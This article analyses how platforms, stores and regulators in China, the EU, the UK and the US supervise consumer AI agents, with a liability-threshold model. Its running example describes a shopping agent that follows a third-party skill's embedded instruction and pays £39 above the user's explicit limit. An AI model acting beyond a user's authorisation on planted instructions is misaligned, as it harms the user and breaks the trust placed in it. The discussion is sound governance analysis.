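# Platforms as front-line supervisors of consumer AI agents

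## What does it mean for a platform to supervise an AI agent?

A platform supervises AI agents when the company that runs or distributes them decides which ones the public may use, watches how they behave, and acts against those that cause harm. A public regulator serves only as a backstop, if it is involved at all. This arrangement matters mainly for everyday consumer products. Governments that regulate AI by risk concentrate their controls on sensitive fields such as justice and education, and these controls usually don't cover an agent that orders groceries or tidies a private inbox. Someone still has to keep harmful agents away from people's bank cards, and the companies that hold the server logs or the catalogue of agents are the obvious candidates.

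Social networks, online marketplaces and app stores have done comparable work for years. How well the lessons from that work apply to AI agents depends on how closely an agent resembles what these companies already police.

### Agents, chatbots and posts

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a private person, such as buying, booking or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes systems that break a goal into subtasks, fetch live data, remember past interactions and may make payments for the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used a stricter test to pick 30 widely used products. Each had to work with little oversight, cope with loosely worded tasks, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and be able to change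 something on a computer. Thirteen of the 30 are workflow tools for businesses. The rest are chat applications with tools attached, such as ChatGPT Agent, or agents that operate a browser or a device, such as Perplexity's Comet. A more recent consumer example is Meta's Muse, mentioned in the blog post *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026).

According to Staufer and colleagues, chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they read, whereas agents can cause harm directly. For example, an agent can buy a poor vacuum cleaner that a chatbot could only recommend. The user of an agent also gives up control over how the task is done. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the user, from "solution autonomy", which passes to the machine.

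Supervising an agent differs even more from moderating a social-network post. A post stays online, where every moderator sees the same words and readers can report it, and deleting it stops it from spreading. An agent's purchase happens once, often with nobody watching, and whether it was wrong depends on what the user had permitted. Agents also behave differently from run to run, and Reed and colleagues warn that a single breach gives little insight into whether the same service will commit another.

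Many agents can also take add-ons, such as agent skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder of "instructions, scripts, and resources" that an agent can find and load when a task requires it. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025 so that a skill made for one product could work in others. Users can install third-party skills from an agent store, a catalogue much like an app store.

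Suppose a woman asks her shopping agent to replace a broken vacuum cleaner and sets a limit of £150. She has installed a skill, written by a stranger, that promises good deals on appliances. One line in it tells the agent to accept the extended warranty whenever a shop offers one. The agent finds a vacuum for £139, adds a £50 warranty and pays £189.

### Which company is the platform?

At least five kinds of company had a part in that purchase, and people call all of them platforms. They differ a lot in what they could have known about the purchase.

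| Company | Its part in the purchase | What it can typically see | Hosting platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant provider | Runs the agent on its own servers | The £150 limit, the skill's text, each step the agent took | Yes |
| Agent store | Lists the skill | The skill's text, its author, installations, complaints | Yes |
| Device maker, browser maker or app store | Supplies the phone or browser, or lists the agent's app | The app and its permissions, rarely the conversation | Only if it lists agents or add-ons, or runs an agent itself |
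| Website the agent visits | Sells the cleaner and the warranty | An order from a logged-in customer | No |
| Payment network | Moves the money | £189 going to a known merchant | No |

In the table, a hosting platform is a company that runs agents on its own servers, or that lists and distributes agents and add-ons made by others. A store checks other people's work, while an assistant provider checks its own product. The assistant provider is also the deployer, which here means the business that puts an agent into use or offers it to consumers, though legal writers use the term in several conflicting ways. One company can hold several positions. Google, for example, has an assistant, a browser, an app store and a payment service. Sometimes the first row of the table is empty. If a person installs open software such as OpenClaw on a home computer, there may be no assistant provider watching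 the agent's steps, only a store that lists its skills.

Websites already exercise a great deal of power over agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes terms of service as a form of private regulation, in which a site forbids automated access, blocks what it can detect, and may sue those who get around the block. On the paper's reading, a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs the site's permission as well as the user's. The website is therefore a gatekeeper, but it protects its own interests and has no particular reason to care whether the woman stayed within her £150.

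### The four tasks

Admission comes before anything runs. The store decides whether to list the deals skill, and it can first read the instructions, check who wrote them, try the skill out and ask why it needs access to a checkout. The warranty line is hard to judge at this stage because it is ordinary, if slightly pushy, advice for a buyer with no fixed budget. It does harm only when the buyer has a spending limit, which the store has never seen, and the agent fails to enforce it.

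Trial runs help less than one would hope. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending business in 2025. After a poor first attempt, better models and oversight tools improved results in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Models have improved a lot since then, but a trial still covers only the customers the testers thought of.

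Monitoring is the second task, and the assistant provider is far better placed to do it than the store because it can compare the basket with the limit before any money moves. This is arithmetic if the limit is a number, but it takes judgement if the user has said "nothing too expensive". Reed and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that a company must also use technical means to restrict what the agent can do. In the example, that could mean a payment credential that fails above £150, regardless of the skill's instructions.

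Supervision also involves sanctions. The provider can stop the payment or suspend the agent, and the store can delist the skill, ban its author or disable copies that people have already installed. It is less clear who deserves the penalty, because the author wrote a greedy instruction but the provider's agent followed it past an explicit limit. Removing a skill also repairs less harm than removing a post, since the woman has still paid £39 too much and holds a warranty she did not want. The sanction does not help her unless the platform also arranges a refund.

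The last task is reporting to the state how many users overspent, through which skill, and what the company did about it. For agents in a low-risk class, this may be one of the few ways a regulator learns of the problem, because any one person is unlikely to complain much over £39. In a November 2026 letter to ministers about personal AI agents, which Loosemore quotes, Britain's four main digital regulators wrote that companies' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators."

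### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of AI systems subject to the same legal duties. A regime exempts systems in its low-risk tier from filing, testing or licensing by the state. In the European Union's AI Act, most of the substantive duties fall on "high-risk" systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system gets that label either as a regulated product or safety component, or because its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, among them education and the administration of justice. Shopping is not on the list. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. China's framework of May 2026, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates, goes further and names platform governance as one way to supervise lower-risk uses.

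An AI agent's risk tier under EU law depends on how it is used, not on its underlying technology. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. One that answers customers' queries is mainly subject to transparency requirements, unless it also feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

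So a shopping agent can leave the low-risk tier as it gains features. If it arranges for the woman to pay her £189 in instalments, its maker could come under UK financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The law firm Ashurst warns that if the agent gathers offers from many sites, it could count as a search service, with duties to assess the risk of users encountering fraud and other illegal content.

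AI agents in the low-risk tier are still subject to the law. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), the CMA's position is that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even when someone else designed or supplied the agent. But no public body checks agents in this tier before harm occurs.

### Safe harbour, notice and takedown

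A safe harbour is a rule that frees a platform from liability for what others do on it, so long as it meets set conditions. Usually, the platform is protected until it learns of unlawful material, and then it must act. In the procedure known as notice and takedown, someone reports material as unlawful and the platform removes it. Reed and colleagues find this approach in both the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, although the British law adds duties to look for some harmful content without waiting for a report.

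Both laws were drafted with other people's content in mind. That describes a skill in a store reasonably well, since a third party wrote it and the store displays it. It is a poor description of the £189 purchase, which no user uploaded and the provider's own system carried out. Reed and colleagues cite a similar gap in an investigation of the social network X by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Ofcom could examine how X handled the risk of users encountering illegal AI-generated images there, but its powers did not cover the standalone Grok service's creation of such images. American law is unsettled too. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) treats it as an open question whether Section 230, the statute that shields US platforms from liability for users' content, covers agents that compile and present material themselves.

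Notice is also a problem, because readers can complain about a post, but the woman is probably the only person who would discover the warranty, perhaps weeks later when she checks her card statement. A rule that depends on what a platform knows can also give it a reason not to find out. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors little can plausibly say it did not know, while thorough monitoring produces the evidence against it.

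### Mistakes, and four worries

Any check on agents or skills makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item that the check flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it passes. Suppose a store lists 10,000 skills, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1%. Its scanner catches 90 of those 100 and has a false positive rate of 5%, so it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless skills. Ten harmful skills get through, and about five out of six flagged skills are harmless. The platform chooses how strict the scanner is, and a stricter setting would catch some of the ten but also flag more harmless skills.

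The first worry about leaving that choice to a company is over-removal, which means blocking what is lawful and harmless. An overly cautious store might delist every skill that interacts with a checkout, including the ones that help people spend less. Pattison and colleagues report that websites already do little to distinguish malicious bots from agents acting with a user's express authority.

Under-enforcement is the opposite failure, when a platform allows something to keep running that breaks the law or the platform's own rules. This can happen even with a good scanner. The store may have forty complaints about the warranty skill and nobody assigned to read them, or it may have read them and kept the skill because it was popular.

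The worry about opacity is that outsiders may be unable to tell a careful platform from either of these. Staufer and colleagues reviewed public documents on the 30 agents they studied and found no information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the record, and four companies sent substantive comments.

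Capture occurs when supervision serves the supervisor or the supervised instead of the public. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers and deployers may steer agents towards their own interests, and that no rule currently requires them to disclose the conflict. It recommends a legal duty of loyalty to the user. In the United States, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) has circulated a similar draft bill. It would require an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to act in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee does. One might want such a duty in the vacuum cleaner example, because an assistant provider that took a commission on warranties would lose money every time its monitoring caught an overspend.

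## Which governments leave low-risk agents to platforms?

In May 2026, China put in writing that it leaves low-risk agents to platforms. The result is similar in the European Union, where the AI Act imposes few duties on an ordinary shopping agent, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes many on companies that store or list what other people have made. The UK and the United States mostly hold the business behind the agent responsible, whether or not it is a platform.

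### China's Implementation Opinions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents on 8 May 2026, together with the state planning commission and the industry ministry. Most of the document's 38 numbered items promote agents in fields from farming to public tendering. Ten deal with safety and governance, and three of those contain nearly all the provisions that matter for consumer products.

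Item 11 sets up the tiers. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulator decide where agents may operate, and can apply filing, testing and product recalls. For "lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work", Geopolitechs' translation lists "compliance self-assessment, information reporting, platform governance, and industry self-regulation". So the maker checks its own agent and reports some information, while platforms and trade bodies handle the remaining supervision.

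Item 13 adds a little detail on the last two. Industry associations and major companies are to write joint rules on whether agents work as they should, how their algorithms behave, intellectual property and fair competition. The authorities will also "guide" development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers towards "fair and reasonable platform rules", user agreements and privacy policies that set out the rights and responsibilities of both sides. The item does not list consumer groups among the rule-writers or refunds among the subjects.

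Item 14 adds a credit evaluation scheme run by industry organisations, roughly a shared record of good and bad conduct. It covers abuse of the technology, induced consumption, false advertising and hiding defects. Joining is voluntary, so the people it is meant to catch can decline to join.

Item 6 divides decisions into those reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may take alone, and agents must stay within what the user authorised. The vacuum cleaner purchase clearly breached item 6 because it exceeded the woman's spending limit. The skill's author might also have a case to answer for induced consumption under item 14, if the author had joined the scheme. Neither item provides for a refund of the woman's £39.

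### What the Opinions leave open

The text doesn't specify whether shopping agents belong in the low-risk tier. Geopolitechs' commentary refers to "consumer and office-use scenarios", but item 11 itself mentions only daily entertainment and office work, as examples. Online shopping and bill payment appear in item 22, which lists uses that the agencies want to encourage. The agencies can encourage a use without classifying it as low-risk, and payments are close to finance, which most governments regard as sensitive. The most likely reading is that shopping counts as everyday use until a regulator decides otherwise, but a company planning a product would want that confirmed.

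The text doesn't define "platform governance" either. The term could mean a duty on agent stores to vet every skill before listing it, or just a non-binding request that they have terms of service. The text sets no standard for admission and no deadline for acting on a complaint, and it gives the author of a delisted skill no right of appeal. It also doesn't specify which companies should do the supervising. Item 13 addresses development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers together, although they differ in what they can see.

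The Opinions give just as little detail about information reporting. Either a monthly count of purchases above users' limits or a yearly letter saying that all is well would satisfy the wording, though only the count would be useful to a regulator. The Opinions also don't say who receives the reports. Self-assessment has some support, since item 11 calls for better testing tools and item 12 for outside testing services whose results different bodies would recognise. But until the authorities publish criteria to test against, two makers can honestly assess the same agent and reach opposite conclusions.

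Some of this vagueness is presumably deliberate. The three agencies say they will monitor how the policy works and adjust it, and fixed definitions could become outdated for a product that changes every few months. But a platform that receives no instructions will follow its own preferences. The state also hopes such platforms will grow, since item 36 promotes the creation of agent software stores as a sales channel.

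The low-risk tier is also only a partial exemption. The Opinions are meant to fit with existing law, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that can sway opinion or mobilise people. Many consumer agents run on models that went through that process. The tier spares these agents an additional check, but the underlying models remain on file with the state.

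### Are the Opinions binding?

The full text of the Opinions contains no commencement date and no fines, and the official sources don't support some secondary accounts' description of them as binding from 15 July 2026. The government's English notice, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the Opinions "implementation guidelines" and also gives no date on which they take effect. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official presents them as a concrete measure for carrying out the "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims for agents and smart devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027. A timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry lists only their adoption on 8 May.

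The July date belongs to a different instrument, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services. These cover AI companions and similar products, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The two are easy to mix up because overlapping groups of agencies issued them within a month of each other, and Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, presents them side by side as developments of July 2026.

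The measures on companions and the "Opinions" have quite different legal forms. Five departments issued the measures as Order No. 21, according to the Japanese translation of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Chinese ministries use numbered orders for departmental rules, which bind companies. "Opinions" are policy documents one level lower, and under China's Administrative Penalty Law they cannot create penalties. To fine an agent store now, a regulator would have to use a power in another law, such as one on data protection.

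A Chinese platform company that ignored the Opinions would be taking a considerable risk, even if the text sets no fine, because they are a joint policy of its three most important regulators. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners whose comments appear in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, describes the Opinions as a supporting document for the AI+ policy. He says they were written for governments, state-owned firms and the big platform companies, and that legislation will follow.

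The July measures do not cover ordinary shopping agents. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that services without such interaction are not covered. The measures do provide an early example of how platforms respond to a binding rule. Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen moved to disable custom humanlike agents shortly before the deadline. Disabling the whole feature is quicker than working out which of the many user-made agents the rule would cover.

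### What has followed since May

Since then, there have been standards, industry pledges, one draft regulation that could matter a lot, and a notice about phones, but no rule that specifies what "platform governance" requires of an agent store.

The standards came first. On 26 June China's market regulator published a seven-part national standard on how agents connect to one another, including a unified identity system. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) compares this system to an identity card. The system would help a store that bans a skill's author, or a website that blocks an abusive agent, recognise the same party when it comes back under a new name. An identity code does not show whether a particular purchase was within the user's limit.

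The pledges have come from the companies themselves. In July, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other firms signed a pact on how agents handle personal data. A trade body that TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) calls the China Internet Association drew it up. In November, 20 organisations launched a broader Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), its eight measures include user protection and better internal oversight, but also faster deployment of agents in industry. The founders agreed to oversight by industry associations and the public. A research institute under the industry ministry led the group, so the state is involved in this "self-regulation". That may make the promises more credible than a purely private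 code, though outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to refine its internal oversight.

In September the government also issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which outlines principles, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

The draft regulation revises China's basic rules for internet services, which date from 2000. Under the version the CAC released for comment in July, anyone offering an internet information service in China would first need approval from the telecoms authority. Providers would have to run systems for registering users, managing accounts, inspecting public information and handling emergencies. Serious violators could be put on a list that bars them from the business. In CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the law professor Wang Limei counts agents among the forms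 these services now take. She also says the draft would push platforms to invest in moderation instead of relying on safe harbour rules.

If the final text follows that reading, the state would approve the company, and the company would supervise its low-risk agents. Losing that approval would be a far heavier penalty than a bad mark in a voluntary credit scheme, and the risk of losing it would make platforms more cautious about what they list. But the draft mainly targets rumours, online abuse and fake accounts, and its inspection duties concern published information, which doesn't include an agent's purchases.

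The most concrete step so far is a notice the industry ministry issued on 6 November on phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent already installed. Zhou (2026) reports in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* that the notice provides for risk assessment and for changes to the testing that telecoms equipment goes through before it may connect to the network. It covers the permissions an agent uses, how the agent carries out tasks and the protection of users' rights. Before offering users an over-the-air upgrade to the agent, a maker must prepare a plan, have experts assess it and seek comments.

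The state testing regime for preinstalled agents does not follow the tiers. A shopping assistant downloaded from a store may be checked only by the store, while much the same assistant preinstalled on a phone comes under state testing. This makes some sense because a preinstalled agent often has deep access to the device and reaches millions of people who never chose it. Zhou's report does not link the notice to the Implementation Opinions, and it would be a mistake to treat the notice as the rulebook that the Opinions lack.

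In the notice, the Chinese ministry also calls for a mechanism through which app developers declare in advance whether they consent to agents operating their apps. The same issue arose in an American court in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Declaring consent in advance costs less than litigation, but a developer with its own rival agent has an obvious reason to refuse.

### The European Union: little on the agent, more on the host

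The AI Act imposes fairly light duties on providers of consumer agents outside its high-risk class. They must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and may not use manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Authorities can also act against these agents if they endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. For everything else, the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which resembles China's reliance on industry self-regulation. The Act doesn't assign supervision to platforms, and other laws partly fill the gap.

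The most important of these is the DSA, which sorts companies by what they do with other people's information. A hosting service stores information that a user provides, at that user's request. It must offer an easy way to report illegal material, and must explain its decision to the person whose material it removes or restricts. In return it keeps its safe harbour, and no authority may impose a general duty to monitor everything it stores.

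Hosting services that also spread the material they store to the public count as online platforms and have extra duties. Users can challenge their decisions through an internal complaints system and then before an outside dispute body. Platforms must suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal material. If consumers can buy from traders through a platform, it must collect and check the traders' details. Small companies are exempt from most of these extra duties, which could matter for agent stores, since a handful of volunteers can run one. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU are in the top class. They must undergo yearly risk assessments and outside audits, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

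An agent store fits this scheme well because its catalogue of skills works much like Apple's App Store and Google Play, which the Commission already treats as very large online platforms. But the DSA's compulsory procedures mainly concern illegal content, and the warranty skill's advice to accept an extended warranty is probably lawful. A store could read forty complaints about the skill, decide that it breaks no law, and leave it up without breaching its duties on illegal content. The store's own terms determine whether greedy but lawful skills are banned, and the DSA requires the store to apply those terms carefully and proportionately.

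The woman's purchase fits much less well, so ChatGPT's status matters. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had put its search feature's EU audience at about 120 million people a month in 2025, far above the threshold. The main duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they should apply from around the end of December.

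Because ChatGPT is a designated search engine, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce its "systemic" risks, including risks to consumer protection, and submit to independent audits. But search engines don't have the DSA's duties to receive and act on notices about illegal content, run a complaints system or check traders' identities. The legal definition of a search engine covers searching the web and returning results. Finding a vacuum cleaner plausibly fits that definition, but paying for it doesn't. The designation alone doesn't settle whether OpenAI must consider purchases in its risk assessment. It might have to, because the assessment extends to systems related to the service, but it might also argue that a checkout is a separate product.

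The DSA could also apply to ChatGPT through custom GPTs, which are versions that users set up with their own instructions and files and can share with others. OpenAI stores those instructions at the user's request, which matches the DSA's definition of hosting almost word for word. If the user publishes the GPT for anyone to find, OpenAI also looks like an online platform for that part of its business. The argument seems strong, and it would not depend on audience size, so notice and takedown would apply to custom GPTs regardless of the search designation.

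The DSA's hosting rules deal with what users supply. The user supplies a custom GPT's instructions, but OpenAI's model produces what follows from them. On this reading, a harmful custom GPT is hosted material that OpenAI must remove on a valid notice if it is illegal, while a bad purchase made with a harmless one remains OpenAI's own conduct. Ordinary consumer and contract law would then apply to the purchase, and OpenAI would have no safe harbour.

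EU law doesn't help much with small losses either. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for purely financial losses such as the cost of an unwanted warranty. For those, a buyer would need to rely on consumer law or the contract with the provider.

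### The UK and the US: duties on the business behind the agent

Britain has no general AI licensing law, so it has no low-risk tier of agents to exempt. In a joint statement of 30 October 2026, UK regulators said that deployers stay responsible for the agents they put into use. The statement extends the position that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had already taken on consumer law. The CMA can now decide without going to court that a firm has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of global turnover.

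The effect on platforms is indirect but considerable. The assistant provider in the vacuum cleaner example is a deployer, so the fact that a stranger wrote the skill is a poor excuse for ignoring the £150 limit. Although nobody has appointed the provider as a supervisor, it expects to be blamed, so it has a reason to check skills, watch purchases and switch off whatever repeatedly gets it into trouble.

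This kind of responsibility falls on whoever put the agent into use, and an agent store that only lists a skill may not have done so. If the woman runs open software at home with a skill from such a store, there may be no business deployer to hold responsible. The principle works better for large companies with their own assistants than for the loosely connected volunteers and strangers behind an open agent.

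The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) starts from a similar position. Its main statute bans unfair or deceptive business practices and makes no exception for AI, so it applies to a company whose AI agent misleads customers just as it does to one whose salesman misleads them. US courts have long accepted that a firm can be liable under this statute for what its sales agents say.

The FTC has been less consistent about companies that supply tools that others can misuse. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce detailed but invented customer reviews, and obtained a consent order. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set that order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. An agent store is more like Rytr than like a firm whose own salesman lies to customers, because it supplies something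 that other people use. For now, it probably faces less risk of FTC action than the company whose agent does the buying.

Getting money back is harder still. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the FTC's main routes to refunds, and individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. A person with a £39 complaint, or the dollar equivalent, would have to rely on a state consumer law, the contract, or the company's willingness to give a refund.

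### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act takes a different approach from all of these. The bill, now before the Senate as S. 5051, follows a draft his office circulated earlier. It would create a class of registered agents with fiduciary duties to put the user's interests first, give private certifiers a part in vetting these agents, and place access duties on large platforms.

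The bill's access duties would require a large platform to deal with agents it might prefer to keep out, whereas in China, and to some extent in the EU, the platform decides which agents to admit. Someone other than the platform would therefore have to decide which agents deserve access, and the bill would use registration and certification for this. That is attractive when the platform has a rival agent of its own. But it also requires trust in the certifiers, who could find it hard to fail a customer if agent makers choose and pay them.

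For the shopping agent, the fiduciary duty would probably matter more than the certificate. A certifier examines an agent before or between purchases and, like the store, would not have known about this woman's £150 limit. A duty of loyalty applies at the moment of purchase. An agent that spent £39 more than she allowed, on a warranty she hadn't asked for, would have trouble showing that it had put her interests first.

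The bill is not law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Warner or someone else would have to reintroduce it.

| Regime | Who admits agents? | Who monitors them? | Who sanctions? | Who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, low-risk tier | Makers assess themselves and platforms apply their own rules; the state tests devices with preinstalled agents | Platforms and industry bodies, with undefined reporting | Platforms and voluntary credit schemes; regulators only under other laws | The Opinions don't say; general law applies |
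| EU, ordinary consumer agents | No state approval; stores decide what to list | Providers watch their own agents; hosts respond to notices | Hosts first, then national authorities or the Commission | Usually the provider or seller, under consumer or contract law |
| UK | No state approval; the deployer decides | The deployer | The CMA and other regulators | The deployer, if it broke the law or its contract |
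| US, current federal law | No state approval; the company decides | The company | The FTC, for unfair or deceptive conduct | The company, mainly through state law or contract |
| US, AI AGENT Act (not law) | Registration, with private certifiers | Certifiers in part; the agent's provider remains closest to its conduct | Public enforcement, with certification as a further check | A provider in breach of its fiduciary duty is the natural candidate |

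## Why would a platform remove too much or too little?

A platform bears only part of the damage a harmful agent does and collects only part of the value a useful one creates. It will tend to remove too little if its share of the damage is smaller than its share of the value, and too much if it is larger, even if its staff are competent and honest. Legal scholars worked out most of this reasoning for accountants, message boards and online shops, and it applies fairly directly to agent stores.

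### Enlisting a gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) studied when the law should impose what he called gatekeeper liability, which penalises private parties who did not commit a wrong but could have disrupted it by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant, for example, can refuse to sign off a client's false accounts. An agent store can similarly refuse to list a skill.

Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability was likely to succeed only under four conditions:

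- There is serious misconduct that workable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves can't deter.
- The gatekeeper's private reasons to step in are missing or too weak.
- The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Agent stores easily meet the condition about penalties, since a skill's author may be anonymous and unable to pay damages. It is less clear that they meet the condition about reliability, because skills follow an open standard and an author banned from one store can offer the same folder of instructions through another. An assistant provider is better placed to meet this second condition, at least for agents that run on its own servers.

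Regulators have used the idea widely since 1986. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) describes rules under which firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect the third parties they deal with, and must pressure or punish violators. He considers this promising for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme gives the firm broad "unaccountable authority".

Kraakman's conditions help to decide whom to enlist as a gatekeeper, but how strict that gatekeeper will be depends on what it gains and loses from each decision.

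### A removal threshold

A simple model explains most of why a platform removes too much or too little. In it, a store assigns probability p to a skill being harmful and earns b from hosting it. If the store keeps a skill that proves harmful, it loses L, which covers damages, fines and lost goodwill. If it removes a harmless skill, it loses c, perhaps because it has to handle an appeal or because annoyed authors leave.

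On average, keeping the skill is worth b − pL to the store, and removing it is worth −(1 − p)c. The store therefore removes the skill when

pL > b + (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > (b + c) / (L + c).

Society's losses differ from the platform's. Society loses H if a harmful skill stays up and v if a useful one comes down, so removal is better for society when pH > (1 − p)v, or equivalently when p > v / (H + v).

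In an invented example, a useful skill is worth £20 to the public and a harmful one costs it £80, so the public is better off if the store removes any skill with more than a 20/100, or 20%, chance of being harmful. The store earns £1 from hosting a skill, loses £1 by removing a harmless one, and loses L by hosting a harmful one. If L is £99, the store removes anything with more than a 2% chance of being harmful, including many skills that are almost certainly fine, which is over-removal. If L is £3, it removes only skills with more than a 50% chance of being harmful, which is under-enforcement. If L is below £1, it never removes anything, because the £1 it earns from hosting is more than it would lose even if the skill were harmful.

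An L that low is quite plausible for small consumer losses. Suppose the store earns £1 each time someone uses the warranty skill from the vacuum cleaner example, each user loses £39, and one in fifty gets the money back from the store. The average payout is 78p, so the store profits from keeping the skill even when it is certain that the skill is harmful. If it had to refund every victim, it would lose money by keeping the skill.

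Higher earnings have the same effect as lower liability. When L is £9, a store that earns £1 per skill removes a skill at society's threshold of 20%, but one that earns £4 waits until 50%. This is a reason to worry about any platform that takes advertising money from scammers.

The scanner example from earlier shows how much L can affect a store's decision. Only about 15% of the flagged skills (90 of 585) were harmful, which is below society's threshold. Deleting all 585 would prevent £7,200 of harm but destroy £9,900 of value. The store facing £99 would still delete them all, while the store facing £3 would keep them.

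The best response would be to review the flagged skills properly, but the simple model doesn't include that option. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a fuller model, built with the economist Pengfei Zhang, in which a platform can also pay to find out for certain whether an item is harmful. Suppose a proper review costs £4 per skill. Reviewing all 585 would cost £2,340 and leave only the useful ones, for a net social gain of £7,560, compared with £2,700 from leaving everything up. But the store loses at most £2 by removing a harmless skill (its fee plus the cost of a wrongful removal), so it won't spend £4 to save one, and the stricter store deletes all 585 without reviewing them.

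If a review cost £1, the store facing £99 would start reading the flagged skills, but the store facing £3 still wouldn't. So cheaper review, which AI could well provide, may reduce over-removal sooner than under-enforcement.

The model also treats reputation and competition crudely. Lost goodwill can count toward L or c, but only if users notice what happened and blame the store. If users can easily switch stores, L rises when they leave after a bad experience, and c rises when they leave because useful skills keep disappearing. Competition can therefore make a store either stricter or more lenient.

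Another omission is the option to restrict a skill rather than keep it unchanged or delete it, which matters more for agents than for posts. An assistant provider can leave the warranty skill installed but refuse any payment above £150. This prevents most of the harm and keeps most of the value, and nobody has to estimate p.

### What the law does to the threshold

Liability rules work mainly by changing L. With the same invented numbers, and ignoring fines and reputation, the main options look like this:

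| Rule | What the store pays for a harmful skill it keeps | When it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket immunity | Nothing | Never |
| Strict liability | £80 | Above 2.5% |
| Negligence, with a clear standard set at 20% | Nothing up to the standard, £80 beyond it | Above 20% |
| Safe harbour with notice and takedown | Nothing before a notice, £80 after it | Never before a notice, above 2.5% after it |

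Under strict liability, a platform pays for harm however careful it was. If the store in this example had to pay the full £80 of harm, it would remove far too much, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only £1 of the £20 benefit. The ideal payment here is £9, about a ninth of the harm, which a court would have trouble explaining to a victim.

Under a negligence rule, a platform pays only if it was careless, which in theory solves the problem. If everyone knows that a careful store removes skills with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, the store will do the same. But the court has to work out the value of useful skills as well as the harm from bad ones, and the store has to guess what the court will decide. Suppose a skill has a 10% chance of being harmful, so it should stay up. If the store thinks there is a one in ten chance that a court would find it careless, its expected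 payment is £8 and it keeps the skill. If it thinks the chance is one in four, the expected payment is £20, its threshold for removal falls to 9.5%, and it removes the skill. A vague negligence standard can therefore work much like strict liability.

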